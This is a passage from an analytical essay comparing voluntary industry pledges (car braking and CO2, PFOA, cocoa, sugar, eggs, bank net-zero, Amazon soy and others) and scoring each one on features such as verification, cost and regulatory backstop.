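Survey experiments are also limited evidence about legislation, because participants react to a short description without the lobbying and competing arguments of a real campaign, and a change in their answers may not last. Even a lasting change might matter little if the law had almost no chance of passing. In that case, a modest voluntary programme could still be better than nothing.

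Supporters of voluntary schemes can also reply that a scheme may prepare the way for a law. It can show that a new technology works, reveal what it costs and give regulators a tested way to measure compliance. It can change which firms want regulation, too. A company that has spent $10 million on filters to keep its pledge may begin to lobby for the law it once hoped to avoid, because making its rivals spend the same amount would remove their cost advantage.

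This reply is compatible with the survey experiments, since a scheme could reduce support for a law at first and make one easier to write later. A scheme can also weaken the case for regulation if firms learn from it that compliance is expensive. American metal finishers had a voluntary programme, and the regulator still exempted them from its final rule because of the cost.

Governments can reduce the danger by deciding, before they accept a pledge, what will happen if it fails. Britain did this in its energy agreements through an existing tax, so enforcement did not depend on reviving public demand for a new law. A government that wants to use a pledge as a pilot could similarly pass the law first, delay its start, and publish a test for whether the industry has done enough to avoid it.

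## Pledges on cars, chemicals, cocoa, sugar and eggs, case by case

Researchers can test the effect of an auditor or a label on its own, but a real pledge combines several features and runs for years while prices, technology and governments change. Case histories follow pledges through these changes. A single case can disprove the claim that a feature is always sufficient or always necessary, and comparing similar cases can rule out some explanations. The scores below apply the earlier tests to each pledge as it stood when the firms made it.

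### Automatic emergency braking in the United States

Automatic emergency braking slows a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2016, the 20 carmakers pledged that by September 2022 each would fit the system to 95% of the cars and light trucks it made for the American market. The pledge was an agreement with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

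Some carmakers started much earlier than others. NHTSA reported that four of the 20 had made automatic emergency braking standard on more than half of their 2017 models. A year later, ten had fitted it to more than half of their vehicles, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. By August 2020, ten carmakers had fulfilled the pledge, but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020).

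| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had reached 95% |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The late finishers are the best evidence that the pledge had an effect beyond what would have happened anyway. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Fiat, had the brakes on only 43% of its vehicles in 2021 and on more than 95% a year later, according to IIHS. The following year, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each rose by 24 to 26 percentage points, from between 70% and 75%. If the technology had been spreading only because it was getting cheaper, four companies that make such different cars would probably not have jumped by so much just as the deadline arrived.

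The carmakers' pledge was fairly modest. According to IIHS, the automatic brakes had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A rule NHTSA proposed in 2023 would require them to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph. The carmakers also had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to include vehicles weighing 8,500 to 10,000 pounds. The threshold for that year is an average across all of a firm's light vehicles, and General Motors already met it in 2023, when only 6% of its vehicles in that weight range had the brakes.

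IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. It based this estimate on its own finding that the brakes, combined with a collision warning, halve the number of rear-end crashes. Because IIHS helped broker the pledge, an independent estimate would be more persuasive.

Three features were present: a quantified target, participation by competitors covering almost the whole market, and a market reward. The reward came from IIHS and the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, which give better ratings to cars with good crash-prevention systems. The other three features were partly present. The carmakers reported their own percentages, but IIHS published them firm by firm, and anyone could check whether a new car had the brakes. Fitting the brakes cost money but did not delay or remove any model. NHTSA had the power to require the brakes but had not proposed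 a rule.

### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The target was 25% below the 1995 average of 186 g/km, according to DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreement. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The carmakers wanted to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA (2005), a British body for environmental managers.

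The agreement also had an interim target of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003. The average new car emitted about 164 g/km that year, almost 12% less than in 1995, so the industry seemed to be on course. But the interim target left most of the reduction until after 2003. Carmakers could reach it by cutting emissions by less than 1.5% a year, and would then need to cut them by more than 3% a year to reach 140 g/km on time.

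| Period | Average cut per year |
|---|---|
| Needed from 1995 to reach the interim range in 2003 | 1.1–1.5% |
| Needed from the interim range to reach 140 g/km in 2008 | 3.2–3.8% |
| Achieved in individual years, 1998–2006 | 0.6–2.2% |
| Needed in the last three years, as estimated in 2006 | 4.3% |

The first two rows follow from the terms of the agreement. The third comes from ICCT, a transport emissions research group. The last is a calculation by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reported in IEMA (2006). By then the pledge was almost certain to fail. New cars averaged about 154 g/km in 2008, according to the European Environment Agency's monitoring data, so the carmakers had made roughly 70% of the promised cut.

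The European Commission had already announced that it would propose binding limits, and the EU adopted them in April 2009. The regulation set a limit for each manufacturer and a fine for every gram above it. Average emissions fell to about 140 g/km in 2010 and about 120 g/km in 2015. Between 2008 and 2015 they fell by roughly 3.5% a year, much faster than in any year under the voluntary agreement.

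The regulation explains only part of the difference. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide. Official figures also exaggerate the later improvement because they come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and real driving widened during these years. Even so, carmakers seem to have made faster progress once each faced a penalty.

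The pledge had a number, a baseline and a date, and it covered nearly every carmaker in the market, so quantified target and competitor coverage were both present. Third-party verification was partial. Governments collected the data and the Commission reported progress every year, but those reports gave results for the manufacturers' associations (European Commission, 2010). The backstop was also partial, because the threatened law had not been drafted. Low compliance cost was absent, since carmakers had to invest in new engines or sell smaller cars. Market reward was absent too. Even buyers who wanted a car that used less fuel had no reason to favour a company because its trade association was on schedule.

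The two car pledges shared several features but ended differently. One likely reason is cost. Another is that each American carmaker had its own 95% target, while the European target applied to the association as a whole. If a carmaker with a tenth of European sales spent enough to cut its own average by 20 g/km, the association's average would fall by only 2 g/km, and its competitors would share the credit. ICCT notes that the agreement had no binding way to divide the burden. Covering most competitors in a pledge does little to prevent free-riding if no individual company can break it.

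### PFOA in the United States

Manufacturers used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make non-stick and stain-resistant coatings. It persists for a long time in the environment and in people's blood, and it has harmed development in laboratory animals. In January 2006 the EPA asked eight leading companies to make two promises about PFOA and related chemicals, and all eight had agreed by 1 March.

They promised to cut both their emissions of these chemicals and the amount in their products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010. They also promised to work "toward the elimination" of both by 2015, the wording EPA asked for in their commitment letters. A company that worked hard but failed to eliminate the chemicals would still have kept the second promise as worded.

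All eight companies eventually said they had met the programme's goals, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. Most had stopped making and importing the chemicals and switched to alternatives, while others had left the business of PFAS, the wider group of chemicals that includes PFOA. The trade magazine ISHN names only Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis as having met the earlier 2010 target, though all eight told the EPA that they were on track for 2015.

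The EPA was careful to attribute the result to the companies' own statements. It had required annual public reports and a common method of measurement (EPA 2006), and the companies also gave it confidential details. But in the public results for 2015 (EPA 2017), the entry for Arkema's PFOA emissions gives no figures, only a statement that the company met the goals. Verification was therefore partial, since the agency could check more than the public, who had to trust either the companies or the agency.

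Compliance was expensive. The industry developed more than 150 replacement chemicals, and some companies closed whole lines of business. This case therefore shows that firms can keep an expensive pledge, but these firms had strong reasons to do so. In December 2005 DuPont had settled a case in which the EPA accused it of withholding information about the risks of PFOA, and people living near one of its plants had sued over contaminated water. A company that kept using the chemical could expect more lawsuits, whether or not the EPA issued a new rule.

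The regulatory backstop counts as partial, because the EPA had general powers over toxic chemicals but no specific limit ready for PFOA. Its rules on significant new uses did give companies that had paid for replacements less reason to fear that a newcomer would undercut them by selling the old product. Under these rules, anyone who wants to reintroduce certain phased-out chemicals must give the EPA at least 90 days' notice, so that it can review the plan and restrict it if necessary. In 2015 the agency proposed extending the rules to more of the chemicals covered by the pledge.

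The pledge probably covered competitors among American producers, though imported goods could still contain PFOA. The 2010 target was fully quantified, the 2015 target only partly. There was no market reward, since no identifiable group of customers paid more because of the pledge.

The programme's additional effect is smaller than the 95% cut suggests. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, so cuts it had already planned counted towards a pledge it made six years later. The companies also promised only to remove particular chemicals, not to make their replacements safe. GenX, a substitute DuPont introduced, later contaminated drinking water in North Carolina. The companies kept their promise, but some of the harm may have moved to chemicals it did not cover.

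### Child labour in cocoa

The Harkin–Engel Protocol shows what can happen when a government gives up its threat as soon as an industry signs a pledge. Most of the world's cocoa comes from small farms in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, where many children do dangerous work such as clearing land with machetes. In 2001 the US House of Representatives voted for Representative Eliot Engel's proposal to fund a federal label for chocolate made without child slavery. The industry opposed it. Engel and Senator Tom Harkin then negotiated the protocol, a voluntary agreement, with the chocolate companies, and Congress dropped the label.

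The companies promised to have an industry-wide system by July 2005 for certifying that cocoa had been grown without the worst forms of child labour. They missed that deadline and moved it to 2008, then to 2010, according to DW's *Cocoa farming, cheap chocolate and child labor*. In 2010 the parties set a new target that, by 2020, the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors would fall "by 70 percent in aggregate through joint efforts by key stakeholders", in wording quoted by the International Cocoa Initiative.

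In 2020 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a US government-funded survey of the 2018–19 season. It found that 45% of children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas were doing child labour in cocoa, up from 31% in 2008–09. Nearly all of these children were doing hazardous work. If the target meant a cut in the percentage of children affected, it required a fall from 31% to about 9%.

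The survey does not show that the pledge made things worse. Cocoa production grew by around 60% over the decade, which increased demand for labour, and child labour might have risen further without the companies' programmes. But the pledge clearly missed its own target. Richard Scobey, who led the industry's foundation, acknowledged that too many children were still doing dangerous work, according to Fortune (2020). Engel told the magazine that companies wanted to "do the minimum amount they can get away with".

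The 2020 target gave a precise number but was vague about who had to achieve it. "Key stakeholders" included two African governments as well as the companies, and no company had its own share of the 70% to deliver. The chocolate maker Mars said in response to the survey that the problem was "bigger than any one entity", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). This was true, since companies buy cocoa from a very large number of farms through many intermediaries, but it also meant that no company could be blamed individually for missing the target. European carmakers had a similar problem, although they made the cars themselves.

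The original pledge scores as partial on its target, because it had a date but no number. The 2010 version had all three parts. Verification was partial, since independent researchers surveyed the region as a whole rather than each company. Low compliance cost was absent, since Mars alone said it had committed $1 billion to repairing its supply chain. Market reward was partial at best, because shoppers could not tell which chocolate bars involved child labour. The label would have told them, if anyone had been able to verify it. Competitor coverage was partial, since large American chocolate companies took part but many other buyers of West African cocoa did not.

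The score for the backstop depends on the date chosen. The day before the companies signed, it counts as partial, because the House had passed a specific proposal but the Senate had not agreed to it. Afterwards the companies faced only the possibility that Congress would revive the idea. The threat-based models predict that firms will do less in this situation, and the companies did miss every deadline that followed. The case suggests that Engel and Harkin gave up their main source of pressure before they had seen any results, though it does not prove that the label would have worked better.

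### Sugar in England and the soft drinks levy

The British government asked food companies to cut sugar voluntarily, but it taxed sugary soft drinks. The comparison is unusually useful because the same government ran both policies over the same years and measured both with the same kind of data.

Under the voluntary programme, which began in 2016, Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, asked every part of the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's sugar intake, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals, chocolate and yogurt. It measured the average amount of sugar per 100 grams, weighted by sales. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports that, by the ​end of the programme, retailers and manufacturers had cut sugar by 3.5%, while cafés, restaurants and takeaways had cut it by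 0.2% from a 2017 baseline.

The soft drinks levy came into force in April 2018, two years after the government announced it. According to the trade publication Just Food, manufacturers paid 18p a litre on drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 24p a litre on those with more than 8 grams. A company selling 100 million litres a year of a drink with 9 grams would owe £24 million annually. If it changed the recipe to cut the sugar below 5 grams, it would owe nothing.

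| 2015–2020 | Foods in the voluntary programme | Drinks subject to the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | −3.5% | −46% |
| Volume sold | +8.1% | +21.3% |
| Total sugar sold | +7.1% | −34.3% |

The figures showing that total sugar from drinks fell from 135,391 to 89,019 tonnes come from the trade magazine The Grocer. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* (2020) combined nutrition data on 7,377 products with sales figures for 57 companies and found that sugar sales from soft drinks fell by 30% per person between 2015 and 2018. Much of this fall happened before the levy came into force, as would be expected if companies were changing their recipes to avoid it.

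The food figures include the first six months of the pandemic, when people bought more food to eat at home, so the rise in total sugar sold in food is not a fair measure of the programme. The pandemic matters less for average sugar content. A more serious objection is that sugar is easier to remove from drinks than from food. A drinks company can replace it with sweetener and water, but sugar also gives biscuits and chocolate much of their bulk and texture. The levy might therefore have achieved less if the government had applied it to biscuits.

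Results within the voluntary programme support this objection. Sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts but by only 0.9% in chocolate. All these foods had the same 20% target and the same public monitor, so neither can explain the gap. The most likely explanation is the cost of compliance, including the risk that customers would dislike the new recipe. Even the best-performing categories missed the target, though, so cost does not fully explain the programme's failure.

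Sweetened milk drinks allow a closer comparison with soft drinks. The government exempted them from the levy and in 2018 asked companies to voluntarily cut their sugar by 20% by 2021. By 2020 companies had cut the sugar in packaged milk drinks by 29.7% from the 2017 level. The Treasury had given them a reason to do so by saying it would review the exemption in 2020 in light of their progress. Milkshakes served in open cups at cafés and restaurants were largely beyond the levy's reach, and their sugar content rose by 12.7%. The two figures use different kinds of average, and nobody tested whether the changes were statistically significant, but they are consistent with companies responding to a specific threat.

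The food programme had a fully quantified target and strong third-party verification. The agency used commercial data on what people bought, so companies could not hide poor results by declining to report. These features were not enough because, in the condition for keeping a pledge, the agency was very likely to detect a failure (d), but companies lost almost nothing when it did (S).

However, the programme was barely a pledge, because the government announced an "ambition" for the industry and companies did not have to sign anything. Competitor coverage counts as absent because the programme addressed the whole market but did not bind any company. Market reward was also absent, as was low compliance cost, at least for the sweetest foods. The backstop was partial, because the government had mentioned other measures if progress was too slow, without specifying them. The programme might have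 done better with the same target and monitor if large companies had made individual promises.

### Cage-free eggs and better chicken welfare

Animal welfare campaigners persuaded many food companies to make two promises, one about eggs and one about chicken meat. The first was to stop buying eggs from caged hens. According to Open Philanthropy, which funds farm animal campaigns, more than 2,700 companies have made this promise, most with a deadline of 2025.

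The most widely quoted result comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. It found that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. But the alliance tracked 1,147 companies, fewer than half of those that had pledged. The figure also leaves out the large group with a 2025 deadline, which includes many of the biggest buyers. Companies that chose earlier deadlines may have been the ones that expected the change to be easy.

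Counting companies can also exaggerate progress. A reader replying to Betts (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the results, suggested counting hens or eggs instead. If 92 small companies that buy a million eggs each keep their pledges and eight large ones that buy 50 million each do not, the success rate is 92% by company but only 19% by number of eggs.

Results since the 2025 deadline are less impressive. Kroger, one of the largest American grocery chains, missed its target, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. In Canada, 15 of the 46 companies on one scorecard have met their egg pledges, according to Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026). The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reports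 that among American food manufacturers, Hershey, Danone and Campbell's have reached 100% cage-free eggs, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their pledges and do not report on them. Emissions pledges for 2020 often disappeared in the same way.

Some companies have kept their cage-free egg pledges only in their main markets. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, lists ten international companies that pledged to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports using 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2%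 of its American hotels met its commitment in 2025, but none in Greater China did.

Campaign groups compiled all of these tallies, mainly from what companies published about themselves. The groups have reasons to exaggerate both successes, which show donors that campaigns work, and failures, which put pressure on the companies that are behind. The figures for named companies are more useful than the overall success rates because anyone can check them against the companies' own reports.

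Laws explain some of the progress. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, the European Union has banned traditional battery cages since 2012, although it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws may also account for some of the growth in pledges. A national grocery chain that sells only cage-free eggs in California is obeying the law there, whether or not it has made a pledge.

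But the laws do not explain all of the change. In Britain, where enriched cages are still legal, 82% of egg production is cage-free, so customers, retailers or pledges must account for much of the shift. Hershey and Campbell's also went further than the law generally required, since California's rules do not cover eggs used as ingredients in most prepared foods. Cage-free eggs make up 47% of production in the United States and 21% in Canada. Walmart's cage-free share is 27% in the United States and 9% in Canada, and Costco's is 85% and 22.6%. American state laws may have caused part of these gaps by leading farmers to build cage-free barns, which makes the eggs easier to buy throughout the country.

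The pledge on chicken meat is more demanding. Under the Better Chicken Commitment, companies agree to buy chickens from slower-growing breeds, raised with more space and in better conditions, and stunned with gas before slaughter. Most American pledges were due in 2024 and most European ones in 2026. Slower-growing birds eat more feed and occupy a barn for longer, so the extra cost recurs with every flock. A fried-chicken chain has to raise its prices or accept lower profits because chicken is its main product, whereas a biscuit manufacturer may hardly notice a higher price for eggs.

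| Feature | Cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified target | Present | Present |
| Third-party verification | Absent; companies report on themselves | Partial; the commitment calls for outside audits |
| Low compliance cost | Partial; less for firms that use few eggs | Absent |
| Market reward | Partial | Partial |
| Competitor coverage | Partial | Absent |
| Regulatory backstop | Partial; laws in some places | Absent |

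The market only partly rewards companies for keeping either pledge, because much of the reward comes at the start, when campaigners stop protesting. The Humane League reports that 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages, but, as with Fair Trade coffee, shoppers may not pay for what they favour in surveys. Campaigners can resume their protests if a company breaks its pledge, which is a real penalty, although companies with little-known brands have less to fear.

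Comparing egg pledges with chicken meat pledges could be a good test of whether compliance cost matters, since the same campaigners often obtained both from the same companies. The published results are too uneven for a firm conclusion. Mercy For Animals assessed the 46 Canadian companies on both pledges, but the fulfilled pledges in its announcement all concern eggs. This fits the idea that cost matters, but the egg pledges also had some support from the law, and many were older. A better test would take companies that made both pledges for the same country and compare their progress on each after the same number of years.

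## Pledges on climate, forests, tobacco and antibiotics, and all the cases compared

A pledge's features can change after firms make it. Politicians at first supported, or at least tolerated, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and the Amazon Soy Moratorium, but later made it expensive to belong to either. By 2026 the alliance had closed and the largest traders had left the moratorium.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

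The alliance began in April 2021 under the finance initiative of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP FI). Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set 2030 targets for the most carbon-intensive sectors, according to UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024). By October 2022 the alliance had 120 members holding 39% of the world's banking assets, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

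That month, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded information about the alliance from six large American banks. Republican politicians warned that membership could breach antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, particularly if it led banks to lend less to fossil fuel companies. Texas could threaten banks more directly, because a 2021 state law prohibits public contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry, according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas clears Wells Fargo after bank quits Net-Zero alliance*. In October 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether membership made banks boycotters, which could have barred Wells Fargo from underwriting government bonds in Texas. He ended that review when Wells Fargo left the alliance. The Texas Attorney General's Office then announced that it would close its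 reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan because they had left too.

The Texas penalty depended on membership, so a bank could avoid it by resigning, without changing its emissions targets or its loans.

The departures began a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. The dates below come from BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*, Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*, GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, Argus' *Net zero banking body eyes shift from member alliance* (2025), and from the alliance and the banks themselves.

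| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves on the 6th; Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley follow within weeks |
| January 2025 | JPMorgan and Canada's six largest banks leave |
| April 2025 | Members vote to loosen the rules; the Dutch bank Triodos leaves |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on ending membership |
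| 3 October 2025 | The alliance ceases operations |

The April vote replaced guidelines that said banks "shall" set targets with ones that only recommended it. It also changed the temperature goal from 1.5°C to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5" and removed the requirement to support the transition to a net-zero economy. The alliance's chair said that 90% of members supported the reforms, which he hoped would attract more banks. Instead, GTR reports, Triodos announced its exit on the day of the vote, calling the new rules "watered down", and three of the largest European members left within four months. The club models suggest that weaker rules make membership less demanding but also reduce the value of the club's name.

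Barclays said it left because, without most of the global banks, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". UBS (2025) said that it had developed its own expertise and was leaving "like a number of our global peers". Pressure on a few members can cause a whole alliance to collapse. Suppose an alliance has 100 banks and membership is worth $10 million a year to each, falling in proportion as members leave. Political pressure raises the cost of membership to $12 million for ten banks, so they leave, and membership is now worth $9 million. The other banks face no such pressure, but twenty of them have costs of $9.5 million, so they leave next and the value falls to $7 million. Thirty with costs of $8 million follow, which reduces the value to $4 million. The remaining forty have costs of $5 million, so they leave too.

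Share prices fit this account. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and found that, on average, a bank's shares did not react to its own exit. On several exit dates, though, the shares of the remaining members fell. Investors tended to react better to exits by American banks than to exits by others. They had been wary of the alliance from the start. Founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, according to *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, by Yildirim and Vanwalleghem.

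Politics explains better than high profits when the American banks left. Oil and gas had been lucrative since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the banks stayed until the election. High profits do explain why they had little to lose by leaving, and some observers think politics gave the banks an excuse to do what was already profitable. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* points out that European banks that cut their funding to fossil fuel companies lost the business to other banks and private lenders. Lending to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

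Given the high lending figure, it is also unclear whether membership changed anything. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) used European credit records to compare banks with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks did not reduce credit to the sectors they had targeted or increase it to renewable energy projects, and their borrowers were no more likely to set targets or cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. An earlier version of the study also found that, contrary to the usual expectation, the largest banks and those most exposed to polluting industries were the most likely to commit. *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about three other climate initiatives. It followed 59 banking groups from 2015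 to 2022 and found that both signatories and non-signatories had shifted away from high-emission sectors, with no robust difference between them. Its data covered whole industries, so it could not show whether signatories had moved to cleaner firms within an industry.

A bank could leave the alliance and still keep its 2030 targets, and most of the departing banks said they would continue their climate work. When the American banks left, an analyst at the campaign group Reclaim Finance predicted that they would weaken their targets without announcing it. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) assessed 36 large banks and found that some had since cancelled commitments outright and that none had set a new 2030 target in 2026. RBC, Scotiabank and Wells Fargo had withdrawn their targets for individual sectors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate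 Pledges As Global Transition Efforts Show Signs*. European banks scored best, partly because EU law requires them to disclose the emissions they finance.

At its launch, the alliance had a quantified target, since each member had to set numbers, baselines and dates. The market reward was partial, because any benefit to a bank's reputation came mainly from joining. The alliance lacked the other four features: banks reported on their own progress, keeping the pledge in full would have meant turning away profitable borrowers, members held less than half of the market, and no law would have bound them if the pledge failed.

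### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The soy moratorium was stronger and lasted much longer. In 2006 Greenpeace showed that soy from recently cleared Amazon land was reaching the suppliers of supermarkets and fast-food chains. The supermarkets and chains pressed the main soy traders in Brazil, who agreed to stop buying such soy. The final version of the agreement covered land cleared after July 2008, and in 2016 the parties renewed it indefinitely.

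Satellites and the government's farm register showed where farmers had cleared forest, and traders had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule. Independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year, according to AP's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (2026). Satellite monitoring is a stronger check than most pledges have, because it does not depend on what farmers or traders report.

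The share of soy fields created by clearing rainforest fell from 30% to less than 4% while production tripled, according to McGill International Review's *The Unraveling of Brazil’s Soy Moratorium Imperils the Amazon*. The article doesn't date these figures, but other evidence also indicates that farmers changed where they planted. The Brazilian group Imaflora found that between 2009 and 2022, deforestation fell by 69% in the municipalities monitored under the moratorium, even though the area planted with soy in the Amazon grew by 344%. Farmers planted most of the new soy on former cattle pasture.

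The moratorium caused only part of that 69% fall, because deforestation was also declining for other reasons. A study published in *Science* in July 2026 estimated that the moratorium had reduced deforestation in the areas at risk by 35% in its first decade, according to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). The two figures cover different areas and years, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but the 35% is a better estimate of the moratorium's own effect. Even that may be too high for the Amazon as a whole if ranchers who sold their pasture to soy farmers cleared forest elsewhere.

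The traders made the pledge, but farmers bore much of the cost. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. A farmer who owned 1,000 hectares and had cleared 100 of them before 2008 could legally clear another 100, but no participating trader would buy soy grown there. Farmers objected that private companies had imposed a stricter rule than the law. They had more influence over state politicians than foreign supermarkets did.

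On 1 January 2026, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, ended tax benefits for companies in the moratorium. The head of the state's soy producers' association put those benefits at about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. That month the traders' association ABIOVE, whose members include Cargill, Bunge and Cofco, withdrew from the moratorium. Nobody formally dissolved it, but the official in charge of deforestation control at Brazil's environment ministry said it had ended.

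On 12 August Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws, according to EFE's *El Supremo brasileño valida las leyes regionales contrarias a la moratoria de la soja* (2026). AP reports that the court also found the moratorium constitutional. Companies can therefore still make such a pledge, but states can deny them tax benefits for doing so. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

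It is too early to measure the result. The Science study estimated that ending the pact could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years. A soy market analyst interviewed in DW's *Brazil's Soy Industry Gives Deforestation a Green Light* expected no dramatic rise but thought clearing land would become easier. Traders still face penalties for buying soy from illegally cleared land, so the effect of ending the pact depends mainly on how much forest landowners clear legally.

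While it worked, the moratorium had a quantified target of zero, third-party verification and near-complete coverage of the traders who bought Amazon soy. It also had a market reward, because large customers demanded the guarantee. I scored low compliance cost as partial, because traders had to exclude some farms but could buy plenty of soy from older fields. I also scored the legal backstop as partial, because the law prohibited only some of the clearing that the pledge ruled out. The tax laws changed the score for low compliance cost from partial to absent.

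### Four shorter cases

In April 1964, three months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the main American cigarette companies adopted an advertising code. It banned advertising aimed at people under 21 and the use of models who looked younger than 25. The industry hired a former governor of New Jersey, Robert Meyner, to review advertisements and gave him the power to fine companies up to $100,000. The Federal Trade Commission had already proposed compulsory health warnings in cigarette advertisements. But in 1965, the code's first year of operation, Congress required a warning only on packets and barred the commission from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. As with the cocoa protocol, legislators gave up a specific threat before they could know whether the industry would keep its promise. The cigarette maker Lorillard left the code in 1966, and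 a year later the commission told Congress that cigarette commercials still appealed to young people. Congress banned the commercials from television and radio starting in January 1971.

Farmers have long fed low doses of antibiotics to animals to make them grow faster, which helps resistant bacteria to spread. In December 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in Guidance 213, asked drugmakers to remove growth promotion from the labels of antibiotics important in human medicine within three years. All the affected companies agreed, and by January 2017 they had removed this use from all 31 product approvals that included it. According to the FDA, sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell by 33% in 2017, though they rose by 9% the year after. The companies could still sell many of the same drugs to prevent disease, which limited their losses. The pledge was also hard to reverse,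 because once a company had changed a label, farmers could not legally put the drug in feed to promote growth.

Restaurant chains made more demanding promises about the meat they buy. In 2015 McDonald's promised that within two years its American restaurants would stop serving chicken raised with antibiotics important to human medicine, and it announced in 2016 that they had. Chick-fil-A promised in 2014 to serve only chicken raised with no antibiotics at all. It reached that goal in 2019, but in 2024 it replaced that promise with the weaker standard McDonald's had used, citing concerns about supply. The stricter standard costs more because it also rules out drugs that doctors never give to people, including some that control a common intestinal parasite in chickens. A farmer who treats a sick flock with one of these drugs can no longer sell it as "no antibiotics ever". The weaker standard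 still addresses most of the concern about resistance in human medicine.

Oil and gas companies have promised to leak less methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. In 2018 the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, a group of large producers, set a target of losing less than 0.25% of the gas they sold by 2025, and it reported reaching the target by 2020. Companies have traditionally estimated leaks from the type and number of their machines, a method that can miss a few very large leaks. In 2023 the Environmental Defense Fund flew instruments over the main American oil and gas regions and estimated that about 1.6% of the gas produced was escaping. That figure covers every producer in those regions, so it does not prove that the group's members missed their target, but it gives reason to doubt figures based on the traditional method. Under a UN programme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, companies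 now agree to check their estimates against measurements of whole sites. But detecting leaks has not been enough to stop them. In 2024 the UN reported that governments and companies had responded to only about 1% of its satellite alerts about large plumes.

### All the cases side by side

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones on cars, chemicals, cocoa, sugar and animal welfare. Each score describes a pledge at the time the firms made it, but the soy moratorium has a second row for the period after the tax laws. Packaged milk drinks have their own row because they faced a different threat from the rest of the British sugar programme.

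| Pledge | Outcome | Quantified target | Third-party verification | Low compliance cost | Market reward | Competitor coverage | Regulatory backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Kept | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| PFOA, 2015 goal | Kept, by the firms' account | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Sugar in packaged milk drinks | Kept | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present |
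| Antibiotics for growth promotion | Kept | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial |
| McDonald's chicken | Kept | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent |
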